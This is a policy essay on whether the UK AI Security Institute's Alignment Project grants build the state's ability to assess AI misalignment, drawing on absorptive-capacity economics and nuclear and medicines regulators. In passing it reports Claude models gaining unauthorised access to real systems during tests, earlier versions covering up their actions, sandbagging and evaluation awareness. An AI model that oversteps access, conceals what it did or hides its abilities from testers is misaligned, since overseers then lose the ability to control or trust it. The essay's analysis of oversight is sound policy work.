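# Government-funded alignment research as a way to build the state's ability to assess AI misalignment

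## What governments need in order to assess misalignment

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Misalignment occurs when the system pursues something else, or does its task by means that nobody wanted. The UK government's press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) describes the aim of alignment as making AI "behave as designed". It announced the Alignment Project, a grant programme backed by more than £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs the programme, also tests AI models itself. Its counterparts abroad include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce (US CAISI) and the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian CAISI).

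The testing side of that work can come down to an official deciding whether to believe a developer's report. The developer gives the government a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the report rates the model's misalignment risk as low.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a risk report on 14 August 2026 about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that its own staff use. The company raised its misalignment rating from "very low", where it stood in February, to "low". ITmedia's news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, in Japanese, attributes the change to the models' behaviour in tests. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that close calls in the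 company's risk ratings remain "a function of vibes".

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight claims. It resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown and pervasive misalignment if it existed. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, and one of the four supports for that claim is the company's own alignment assessment.

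To judge a document like this, the official must be able to design a test, run it with adequate access, interpret an ambiguous result, find the weak step in the developer's argument, and keep up as models change. Assessment capacity is a government's ability to design, run and interpret tests of an AI model and to judge a developer's own safety evidence, even as models change. An assessor is the government body or staff member that does the judging.

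### Why experience of misuse testing carries over only in part

Much early testing dealt with misuse. A misuse test checks whether a model can help someone do harm, such as by guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or finding a way into a computer network. Testers look for the upper limit of what the model can do, and one clear success is enough to show that it can help. States also already employ people who know these subjects. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what became UK AISI, set out plans to "draw heavily" on existing expertise inside and outside government for tests of dangerous capabilities. It named no comparable pool of experts for loss of control, the heading under which it put misalignment. Developers also addressed misuse first. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) noted that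 the company's safety policy had until then come into force mainly because of misuse by humans.

A misalignment test examines what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic raised the concern that models which write large amounts of critical code for powerful organisations could use that position to manipulate decisions or plant security flaws. The cause, it said, could be a dangerous goal that the model pursues persistently or only in some situations, or a fairly innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

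Testing a model's capabilities and testing it for misalignment both require secure computing, realistic working environments for the model and people who can get the best performance out of it. Capability also matters when assessing misalignment, since a model that cannot hide its actions from a monitor is less dangerous whatever it tends to do. But to assess a tendency, testers need to know how often the model misbehaves and under what conditions. One instance of misbehavior reveals little about either, and a run of clean results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may behave well in the situations the tester thought of and badly in others.

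A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic tries to measure this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

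The percentage alone is of little use to an official, because a model can spot a test and still behave as it otherwise would, in which case the result is not distorted. cheema calls this evaluation invariance. The complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An official who reads that the model rarely misbehaved in the audit therefore cannot tell how far to correct that figure.

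Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). The report also discussed sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, possibly to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. Sandbagging blurs the line between testing for misalignment and testing for misuse, because a misaligned model could spoil a misuse test by hiding what it can do.

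### The assessor's tasks in practice

Good tests are hard to design, even when the model does not react to being tested. Anthropic wrote, in advice to other developers summarised in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Scores can shift with the order of the answer options, or with the choice between multiple-choice and open questions. A test can also measure the wrong thing. If the tester counts refusals, a model that refuses every question about self-harm scores well, even though it fails the person in crisis. Tests for misalignment can have the same problem. The designer has to build a situation that gives a misaligned model an opportunity and some reason to misbehave, but does not look like a test. Someone who has never tried to build one will find it hard to tell whether a developer has succeeded.

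How much a test or review can establish depends on the evaluator's access, and the terms vary widely, even between two reviews by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks later, the company shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the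 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them does not reveal what the extra access changed. But "independently reviewed" can describe quite different amounts of checking, so officials need to know what access to ask for.

Competent people interpret some results in opposite ways. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, during cybersecurity tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after someone had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic has attributed the incidents both to the set-up and to the model. According to a critic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that claim. Anthropic's *Improving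 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and also two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An assessor who relies on the developer's interpretation has to accept whichever one the developer currently gives. To form a separate view, the assessor needs access to the logs, as well as staff who have seen enough of such behaviour to know what is ordinary.

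People who agree on how to interpret a model's behaviour can still disagree about how much it matters. In another risk assessment, Anthropic recorded that a model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases covered up what they did. It still rated the overall risk as very low because it thought this propensity did not significantly raise the chance of serious harm. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about consequences that goes beyond the test results.

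The best public example of someone finding a weak step in a safety argument concerns automated research, but assessing misalignment takes the same skill. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 or any less capable model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It also found a gap in the reasoning, because AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before automating it fully. METR still accepted the conclusion, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

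Evidence from after the release helped persuade METR, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It reasoned in a similar way about sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", found several subclaims weak without further analysis, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An official who must judge a model before release does not have such evidence and must rely entirely on the developer's argument and the government's own tests.

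Finally, a government that can assess misalignment has to maintain that ability as models change. METR's review of the automated-research section, published on 5 November 2026, covered Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. A week after the review came out, cheema was already criticising the documentation for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic lists among the limits of its August report that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. A test that worked on one model may therefore need rebuilding for the next.

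### Hiring, contracting and grants

A government that lacks these abilities can hire people who have them, pay a contractor, or fund outside research and hope to use the results. These routes differ in who chooses the question, who holds the resulting knowledge, and how quickly it arrives.

An assessing body with an in-house team of researchers can choose the question they study and change it the week a new model appears. The staff hold the knowledge, including details that are seldom published, such as which tests failed and why. The body can draw on this knowledge as soon as the researchers start work, but recruiting them may take a long time, and it loses much of the knowledge when they leave.

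Under a contract, the government pays for a specified service or product, such as a set of tests. It sets the question by writing the specification and receives the knowledge on an agreed date, in the form of the product. The contractor usually keeps the underlying know-how unless the terms require a handover. This works only if the government is an intelligent customer, meaning that it knows enough to specify outside technical work, supervise it and judge the result. Without that knowledge, it may pay for a test that a model can recognize as a test.

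A grant is public money for research whose questions and results belong largely to the researcher. The funder chooses a theme and selects proposals but does not dictate the work. Results tend to take a year or more, and no one can guarantee them. They are usually public, which helps the field but gives the funding government no particular advantage, because developers and other governments can use them just as easily. How much the assessor gains depends on its absorptive capacity, which is an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere. That ability depends on what the organisation already knows.

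Real arrangements combine these routes. A company can second its staff to a government team, and a contractor can train the officials who hired it. In the Alignment Project, a member of UK AISI's staff acts as research sponsor and works with a grant applicant on the full proposal. This gives the government some influence over the research question and a staff member who knows the work from the start.

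### The UK AI Security Institute up to February 2025

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The Prime Minister announced the Taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October 2023. The government published the institute's functions and scope on 2 November (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The Taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, which sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

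Ministers gave the Institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to drive basic safety research, and to help governments, companies and researchers exchange information. It had no regulatory power, and it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release one. Its access to models depended on companies' voluntary pledges. Ministers argued that a public body was needed because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results.

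From the start, the AI Safety Institute combined its own staff with outside help. In February 2024 it reported having two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In its third progress report, it said it had 23 technical researchers, aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models for potentially harmful capabilities before their release.

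On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Institute gained a criminal misuse team and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives examples of misuse but not of misalignment: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government must not ignore them.

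The Institute therefore had to assess a risk for which the state had no established profession to call on. Grants can help create one, but they can also produce good science that never reaches the official assessing a developer's report. Does funding outside research improve the Institute's own ability to assess misalignment?

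## What economic theory and older regulators suggest

Economists have asked a similar question about companies: whether a firm needs to do its own research to use what others discover. A firm's discoveries leak to rivals, who read its patents and take its products apart. Economists call these leaks spillovers, and long assumed that anyone could pick up the leaked knowledge at no cost. On that assumption, a firm has less reason to do research that others can copy. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. A firm that does no chemistry will struggle to use a chemistry paper, even a free one.

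The same reasoning applies to a government that funds research and lets everyone read the results.

### How an organisation learns from outside

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) starts from the idea that individuals remember and use new information by connecting it to what they already know. It cites an experiment by Anderson, Farrell and Sauers in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. An official who has read about misalignment tests but never built one is like a student whose first language is LISP. The official may follow a paper about a test and still not see which details made the test work.

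An organisation needs more than a few well-informed people. Often one person, whom Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, follows outside research and explains it to colleagues. This works only if the colleagues know enough to understand the explanation. It works badly when a field is changing quickly and nobody knows which part of the organisation will need a given finding. In that case, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside work. In the Alignment Project, the research sponsor is in the gatekeeper's position. If the sponsor understands a project but the people who test models do not, the knowledge may stay with the sponsor.

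Staff also benefit from knowing who outside the organisation is good at what. This is probably the easiest benefit for a grant programme to provide, since the people who run it read applications from across the field and learn whom to contact when a model does something strange.

Cohen and Levinthal thought that hiring experts or paying consultants can only partly replace the slow work of building expertise inside an organisation, because some of the knowledge that matters is about the organisation's own needs, its routines and the outsiders it deals with. They cite Lee and Allen, who found that new technical staff take considerable time to fit into a firm's work. A researcher who joins a government assessing body from a university may know a great deal about how models deceive their overseers, but nothing about what access a developer will agree to or what officials have to decide that week.

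A firm that stops investing in research in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new findings in it, however valuable. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. Each year's learning builds on the year before, so catching up becomes more expensive. The firm also stops noticing what it is missing, because it "needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately". A government is more exposed to this than a firm because it has no sales whose decline would reveal the problem. It may discover that its assessments were poor only after a model has caused harm.

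### The equation and what follows from it

Cohen and Levinthal put the argument into mathematical form in 1989. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates their equation for what a firm adds to its stock of knowledge in one period:

z = M + γ(θ ΣMⱼ + T)

- z is the knowledge that the firm adds.
- M is the firm's own investment in research.
- Mⱼ is the research investment of another firm, j, and ΣMⱼ is the total for all the other firms in the industry.
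- θ (theta) is the share of that research that leaks out. It runs from 0, if rivals keep everything secret, to 1, if everything becomes public.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research.
- γ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of all this outside knowledge that it can use. It also runs from 0 to 1.

A firm's absorptive capacity rises with its in-house research, M, although each extra unit of research adds less than the one before. A firm that does slightly more research therefore gains the results of that research and a slightly larger share of the outside knowledge in the brackets. The gain per extra unit is 1 + γ′(M) × (θ ΣMⱼ + T), where γ′(M) is the resulting increase in absorptive capacity. This gain is larger when there is more outside knowledge.

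For a government, research grants increase T. A larger T adds nothing if γ is zero, but if γ is above zero it makes in-house staff more valuable, because each of them lets the government use more outside knowledge. A grant programme is therefore not a substitute for an in-house team, and it would be a mistake to cut the team because the grants are going well.

The theory also suggests that some readers will benefit much more than others from public results. Cohen and Levinthal noted that when learning is difficult, research becomes more of a private good, because competitors are less able to use findings that leak. AI developers have research teams that work on these problems every day, so they may get more out of a government's grants than the government does. The money isn't wasted if it makes their models safer, but that does little to help the official who has to check a developer's report.

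### What the data on firms showed

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so Cohen and Levinthal looked for signs of it in research budgets. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where there is more to learn and where learning is harder. Cohen and Levinthal combined Levin and colleagues' survey of research managers with Federal Trade Commission data on sales and research spending. Their sample covered 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, with spending figures from 1975 to 1977. On a seven-point scale, the managers had rated the relevance of eleven fields of science to technical progress in their line of business, and the importance of outside sources such as universities and suppliers.

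Cohen and Levinthal treated basic science as harder to absorb than applied science because its results are less targeted to a firm's needs. As they expected, research spending rose more with the relevance of basic science than with that of applied science. In one version of the analysis, research spending as a share of sales was 0.189 percentage points higher for each one-point increase in the relevance of a basic field, and 0.080 points lower for each one-point increase in the relevance of an applied field. The difference was statistically significant under all three estimation methods.

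The results for outside sources followed a similar order. Knowledge from universities was associated with the most additional research spending, followed by knowledge from government laboratories, suppliers of materials and suppliers of equipment. This matched the study's ranking of the sources from least to most focused on the firm's own problems, although only some of the gaps were statistically significant. If the pattern holds for governments, a university grant requires more of the in-house team than a contract does, because a contractor works on the customer's problem and an academic mostly does not.

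Computer science was an exception. It was classified as an applied field, but its result resembled those of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the field was advancing so fast that firms had to do more research to keep up. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it deserves less weight than a successful prediction, but it may also apply to anyone trying to keep up with AI.

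They also found that in chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more knowledge leaked to competitors. Under the older view, leaks should only have discouraged this spending. The result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the estimation methods.

This evidence is indirect, because the data measure what firms spent rather than what they learned, and industries that depend on basic science may have had other reasons to spend more. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, list later studies that support the theory, covering industries in thirteen OECD countries, individual firms and the pharmaceutical industry. They considered Wakelin's work perhaps the most persuasive. She used one data set to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and found that the innovators' exports responded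 more strongly to other firms' research, as measured in a different data set. Because these studies are all of businesses, the case for applying the theory to a government assessor rests on the mechanism, which seems just as plausible for an official as for an engineer.

Leahy and Neary also criticised the form of the 1989 model, in which the share of outside knowledge that a firm can absorb depends on the firm's own research and not on how much outside knowledge there is. A team of five would absorb the same share of a thousand papers as of ten. A real team would run out of time, so the equation probably makes large grant programmes look better than they are. They also objected to the assumption that in-house research always matters more as learning becomes harder. Where outside knowledge is close to impossible to absorb, a little more in-house research achieves almost nothing. A government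 with one or two generalists working on the subject may be in that position, and would need to hire several specialists before it benefited from grants.

### A worked example with invented values

A simplified version of the equation shows how the pieces fit together for a government. It is an illustration and not an estimate, and all the values are invented. Suppose that an assessing body has 10 units of money. It spends M on its own team and G on grants, so M + G = 10. Its useful knowledge is

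z = M + [M/(M+2)] × r × G

The team's absorptive capacity, M/(M+2), is the fraction of the grants' output that it can use. A team of 2 can use half, and a team of 4 can use two-thirds. The variable r is how relevant the grants are to assessment. If r is 3, each unit of grant money produces three units of knowledge that a team could use if it could absorb everything.

| Case | Team (M) | Grants (G) | Relevance (r) | Share absorbed | Knowledge (z) |
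|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in-house | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5/6 | 10 |
| All grants | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2/3 | 16 |
| Split, then the team shrinks | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1/3 | 7 |
| Split, less relevant grants | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 6 |

With r = 3, the best split is 4 for the team and 6 for grants, which gives 4 + (2/3 × 3 × 6) = 16. Spending everything on grants gives zero because there is no team to use the results.

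Now suppose that the government pays out the grants and the team then shrinks from 4 to 1. Knowledge falls from 16 to 7, which leaves the body worse off than if it had spent all its money on staff who stayed. A body that funds grants therefore also needs a resident team that is still there when the results arrive.

Grants are also worthwhile only if they are relevant enough. With r = 0.5, the 4/6 split gives 6, compared with 10 from hiring alone. The two options are equal at r = 1.5. Below that level, the research may be excellent science, but hiring alone builds more assessment capacity.

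The comparison with hiring alone assumes that the body could find 10 units' worth of people to hire. If it can recruit only 4, it must either spend the other 6 on grants or leave the money unspent. Even the less relevant grants then raise knowledge from 4 to 6. This is probably the best argument for grants in a field with few specialists, though it is weaker if the government has not tried hard to recruit.

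Grants might also make the team itself better at learning, which the example leaves out. *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries* (Lim, 2000) examines ways firms develop absorptive capacity, including links with universities and industry consortia. If working with grant holders gave a team of 4 the learning ability of a team of 5, the split with r = 3 would give about 16.9 instead of 16. But if the time needed for supervision also reduced the team's own research by one unit, the total would be about 15.9, slightly below the original 16. Whether supervision is a good use of a research sponsor's time therefore depends on how much the sponsor learns from the project and passes on.

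### When contracting fails

A government could also try to buy the knowledge it needs under contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should pay a private supplier. If a contract could specify everything the government wanted, the choice would make no difference. But the government often cannot fully specify the quality it wants. In their main example, prisons, a private supplier might save money by hiring unqualified guards and make the prison less safe without breaking its contract.

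In their model, the provider can put effort into cutting costs (e) or improving quality (i). Society's benefit from the service is B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i), and the cost of producing it is C = C₀ − c(e), where B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service in the contract. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort on quality adds β(i), net of the improvement's cost.

A private contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without approval. It keeps the whole saving, c(e), and does not pay for the fall in quality, b(e). To be paid for an improvement, it must renegotiate with the government. Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor keeps half of β(i). A government employee needs approval for either kind of change and is partly replaceable, so the employee receives only a fraction of the gains. The contractor therefore tries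 harder than the employee both to improve quality and to cut costs, but it usually cuts costs too much because it ignores the damage to quality.

Suppose a government contracts out a misalignment test. The contract can specify 500 scenarios, the behaviours they should cover and the delivery date. It is much harder to specify that the scenarios must seem real to a model that does not exist yet. The contractor could write twenty scenarios carefully and produce the rest by changing names and details. All 500 would meet the specification, but a model that learns to recognise the pattern as a test may recognise it every time, and the government would learn very little from 500 clean results.

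The government could try to require realistic tests in the contract, perhaps by setting a maximum score for evaluation awareness. That would help somewhat, but, as in the dispute over Mythos 5.2, the score would not measure how much the model changed its behaviour. The contractor might also lower the score by choosing everyday scenarios in which a misaligned model has no reason to misbehave. And if the contractor's staff noticed something alarming that the specification did not cover, they would have to negotiate for more money before investigating it, or do the work unpaid.

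Misalignment tests may be harder to contract out than prisons. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see the quality of a service, even if it cannot prove it to outsiders such as a court. With a misalignment test, the government may not be able to see the quality at all. They also assume that cost-cutting never does more harm than it saves, though they acknowledge that it can. It could easily do so here, since a contractor's savings on scenario-writing are small next to the harm from wrongly believing that a powerful model is safe. They conclude that, in general, the case for in-house provision grows stronger as cost-cutting does more damage to quality that no contract can protect.

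Contracts, however, are quick, and they give a government access to people it cannot hire. An organisation that has already spent years building tests can start at once, while recruitment takes months and may fail. In theory, contractors also have a stronger incentive than government employees to improve quality, and Hart and colleagues add that competition between contractors typically strengthens the case for using them. A contractor that wants repeat business has a reason to build good tests, provided the customer can tell a good test from a bad one.

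It makes sense, then, for the government to contract out work that is easy to check, such as building a secure computing environment or rerunning a published test. Designing new tests and interpreting strange results are better done in-house. If the government contracts out that work too, someone on its staff should have built a similar test before.

A grant-funded project that began close to an assessor's problem may drift towards a more publishable one, because academics gain a lot from results that other academics admire. This drift would lower r in the worked example. Cost-cutting is not usually the danger with a grant, since academics gain little from doing the work cheaply.

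### What nuclear and medicines regulators do

The intelligent customer idea is a formal expectation in Britain's nuclear industry. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, places primary responsibility for safety on the licensee, the company that holds the licence for a nuclear site. The licensee must control what happens on the site, understand the nuclear hazards, and be able to show that it knows enough about the plant's design and safety case. A company that paid a consultant to write its safety case but could not explain the result would presumably fall short.

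This duty falls on the licensee, not the regulator. The nearest equivalent to a licensee in AI is the developer, so the guidance sets no precedent for what UK AISI has to know. The reason for the duty still applies, though, because anyone who answers for a decision needs to understand the technical work behind it, including work they bought. ONR also has specialist inspectors who assess whether a licensee's organisation is capable enough, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considerable expertise of their own.

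In its *Office for Nuclear Regulation Corporate Plan 2024 to 2025*, ONR also planned to draw on technical assessments by foreign regulators, which it expected to speed up its own assessments of new reactor designs. Using this work takes absorptive capacity, because a British reviewer has to work out which of a foreign assessment's assumptions hold for a British site. That requires some of the same skills as doing the assessment from scratch.

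The 1974 law that created the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gave it its own research office. The office's staff plan and supervise the research, and national laboratories and other contractors do much of it. The parts of the agency that license and oversee reactors can request research they need. Reviewers receive the results as technical reports, guidance and computer programs, which they can use to check a company's calculations themselves.

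This arrangement addresses both weaknesses in the worked example. Reviewers' requests keep the research relevant, and a permanent staff receives the results. The arrangement is still limited because reviewers can request only what they know they need. Cohen and Levinthal's point about lockout suggests that the research office should also have some freedom to study problems no reviewer has raised.

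France used to separate nuclear safety research from regulatory decisions. A public institute, the IRSN, did the research and gave technical opinions to the nuclear safety authority, the ASN, which used them to make decisions. Parliament voted in 2024 to merge the two, and the combined body began work on 1 January 2025. The government wanted quicker decisions as France prepared to build new reactors. Opponents, including many of the institute's staff, feared that experts would find it harder to give unwelcome advice once they worked for the body that made the decisions.

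The merger has not been in place long enough to show who was right. It should increase absorptive capacity, since researchers and reviewers who share an employer can talk more easily. But Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a group whose members all share the same specialised language may stop taking in ideas from outside. This could happen to an in-house team at an AI assessor, and a grant programme would be one way to prevent it. The French state employed the researchers both before and after the merger, so "in-house" can also mean different things.

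The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to the Alignment Project. Since 2011 it has funded university centres for regulatory science, the study of how to judge whether medicines and other products are safe and effective. It funds them through cooperative agreements, which under American law differ from ordinary grants because the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. University researchers and FDA scientists work on projects together, and the centres also run training and scientific meetings for FDA staff. FDA reviewers can therefore learn of results from colleagues who took part in the research, as well as from published papers.

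The university centres add to a large scientific staff that the FDA already employs. They are therefore a reasonable model for UK AISI's research sponsors, but weak evidence for relying on grants where no such staff exists. Their papers and training courses are easy to count, but their benefits are hard to measure, because a better decision about a medicine has many causes and a reviewer may not remember which seminar prompted a good question.

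The same difficulty limits the evidence from the nuclear agencies. They differ in size, legal powers and the reactors they oversee, so their records cannot show that one way of organising research produces better reviews. The records do show that these states, all experienced regulators, have chosen to employ their own technical experts and add outside work to theirs.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

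Reactors change slowly, so a reviewer who learns how a common type behaves can use that knowledge for much of a career. AI models change much faster, and a two-year grant may produce a test for models that nobody uses any more. Research on methods that are not tied to a particular model will stay useful longer, but the in-house team will have to do more work to apply it.

The pace of AI also makes losing staff more serious. Losing several specialists would hurt a nuclear regulator, but the reactors would be much the same by the time it had trained replacements. An AI assessor has less time to recover before lockout becomes a danger, which is one reason the departures from UK AISI in 2026 matter.

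Nuclear regulators can recruit from an established profession, whose members study nuclear engineering at university and gain experience in power companies, national laboratories and navies. Far fewer people know how to test an AI model for misalignment, and many of them work for the developers whose models a government wants to assess. A government that hires or contracts with them gains their skills but may also create a conflict of interest.

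Developers can also pay more than a civil service usually can, and they offer earlier access to the newest models. Specialists also tend to attract other specialists. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, by Aghion and Jaravel, describes earlier work by Aghion and co-authors on how education spending affects growth in American states. Migration of skilled people from less advanced to more advanced states accounted for nearly 40% of the effect. That research concerns whole economies, but something similar could happen between a government office and a developer's laboratory, which would make it hardest for the office to hire when it is furthest behind.

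Nuclear reviewers have two further advantages. They and the companies they regulate accept the same physics, so a reviewer can check a company's calculation by repeating it. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for misalignment. Nuclear regulators can also require a company to explain itself. UK AISI began without regulatory powers, so when a developer declined to explain something, the Institute's staff had to work it out themselves.

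These differences make a capable in-house team more necessary in AI than in the older industries, and also harder to build. Grants might help by funding doctoral students and young researchers whom the assessor could later hire, which established regulators have less need to do. The benefit would take years to arrive, and the developers could try to hire the same people.

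## How the Alignment Project chooses and supervises research

The Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million in funding. The UK government offered researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It also offered companies with alignment products investment from private funders. The first backers included Canadian CAISI, the British public funders UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and the companies AWS and Anthropic.

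The British fund, worth about $20 million, was large for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The fund was much smaller than ARIA's own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) presented the fund as a way to advance the science, and said little about training government testers. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by UK AISI, gives the aim as developing ways to reduce the risks from misaligned systems. It sets two priority questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to, and how to design a system that does not try. Better tests for misalignment might help with either question,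 but neither mentions testing. If the programme makes UK AISI's staff better assessors, that is a by-product of what they learn while choosing and supervising the research.

### From proposal to award

The staff had to do some of this learning before the first application arrived, because they wrote the research agenda. The UK AI Security Institute told researchers it had deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The agenda covered some areas in much more detail than others, largely because the institute's own alignment and control teams, or their collaborators, had already worked on them. Many of the questions concerned scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves. Staff should find it easier to understand results in areas they already know, though they may have the least to learn there. The agenda is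 public, so it will still be useful if the staff who wrote it leave.

Applicants first sent in an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI also asked for links to each team's five most relevant pieces of earlier work. It set the deadline for 10 September and planned to tell applicants the outcome a week later. It could start reading submissions before the deadline.

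UK AISI's own researchers did much of this reading. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives research sponsors the job of judging the quality of eligible proposals. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on 27 November that he and the Alignment Team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 of them very promising (Irving, 2025).

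Reading that many proposals is probably the broadest survey of alignment research a government team could carry out. Even the rejected proposals are useful. If thirty teams propose the same method and all are vague about the same step, the reviewer learns where the method is weak. But most of this knowledge stays with the reviewer. Scores and notes can be kept on file, but a new member of staff won't learn much from a low feasibility score unless the reviewer also wrote down why the idea seemed unlikely to work.

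To pass, proposals had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team had to seem able to deliver. None of these five criteria covered whether the work would help a government assess a model. The closest was actionability, which required applicants to consider how their research fitted "industry or regulatory needs", so a proposal could pass even if it helped only developers.

The innovation criterion may even have made the grants less useful to assessors, because it favoured proposals that went beyond incremental improvements to existing work. An official who has to judge a new model often needs an incremental improvement, such as a known test rebuilt so that the latest model no longer recognises it. UK AISI also told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate impact and long-term change. That is reasonable for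 a fund that wants new ideas in a young field, but it means the selection rules did nothing to raise the grants' relevance to assessment (r in the previous section's worked example).

At a webinar for applicants in August 2025, someone asked UK AISI how it would make sure that the results were practical for regulators and developers, and accessible to the public. In its written answer, UK AISI cited the actionability criterion and acknowledged that it had given no specific operational measures to ensure accessibility.

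UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and assigned each to a research sponsor. The guidance allowed four weeks for this stage, though the answers to applicants put the typical time at three. The sponsor could help the applicant narrow the question, improve the method, think about risks and fit the budget to the work. The institute confirmed in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published when it announced the awards, that its team had worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would make a difference.

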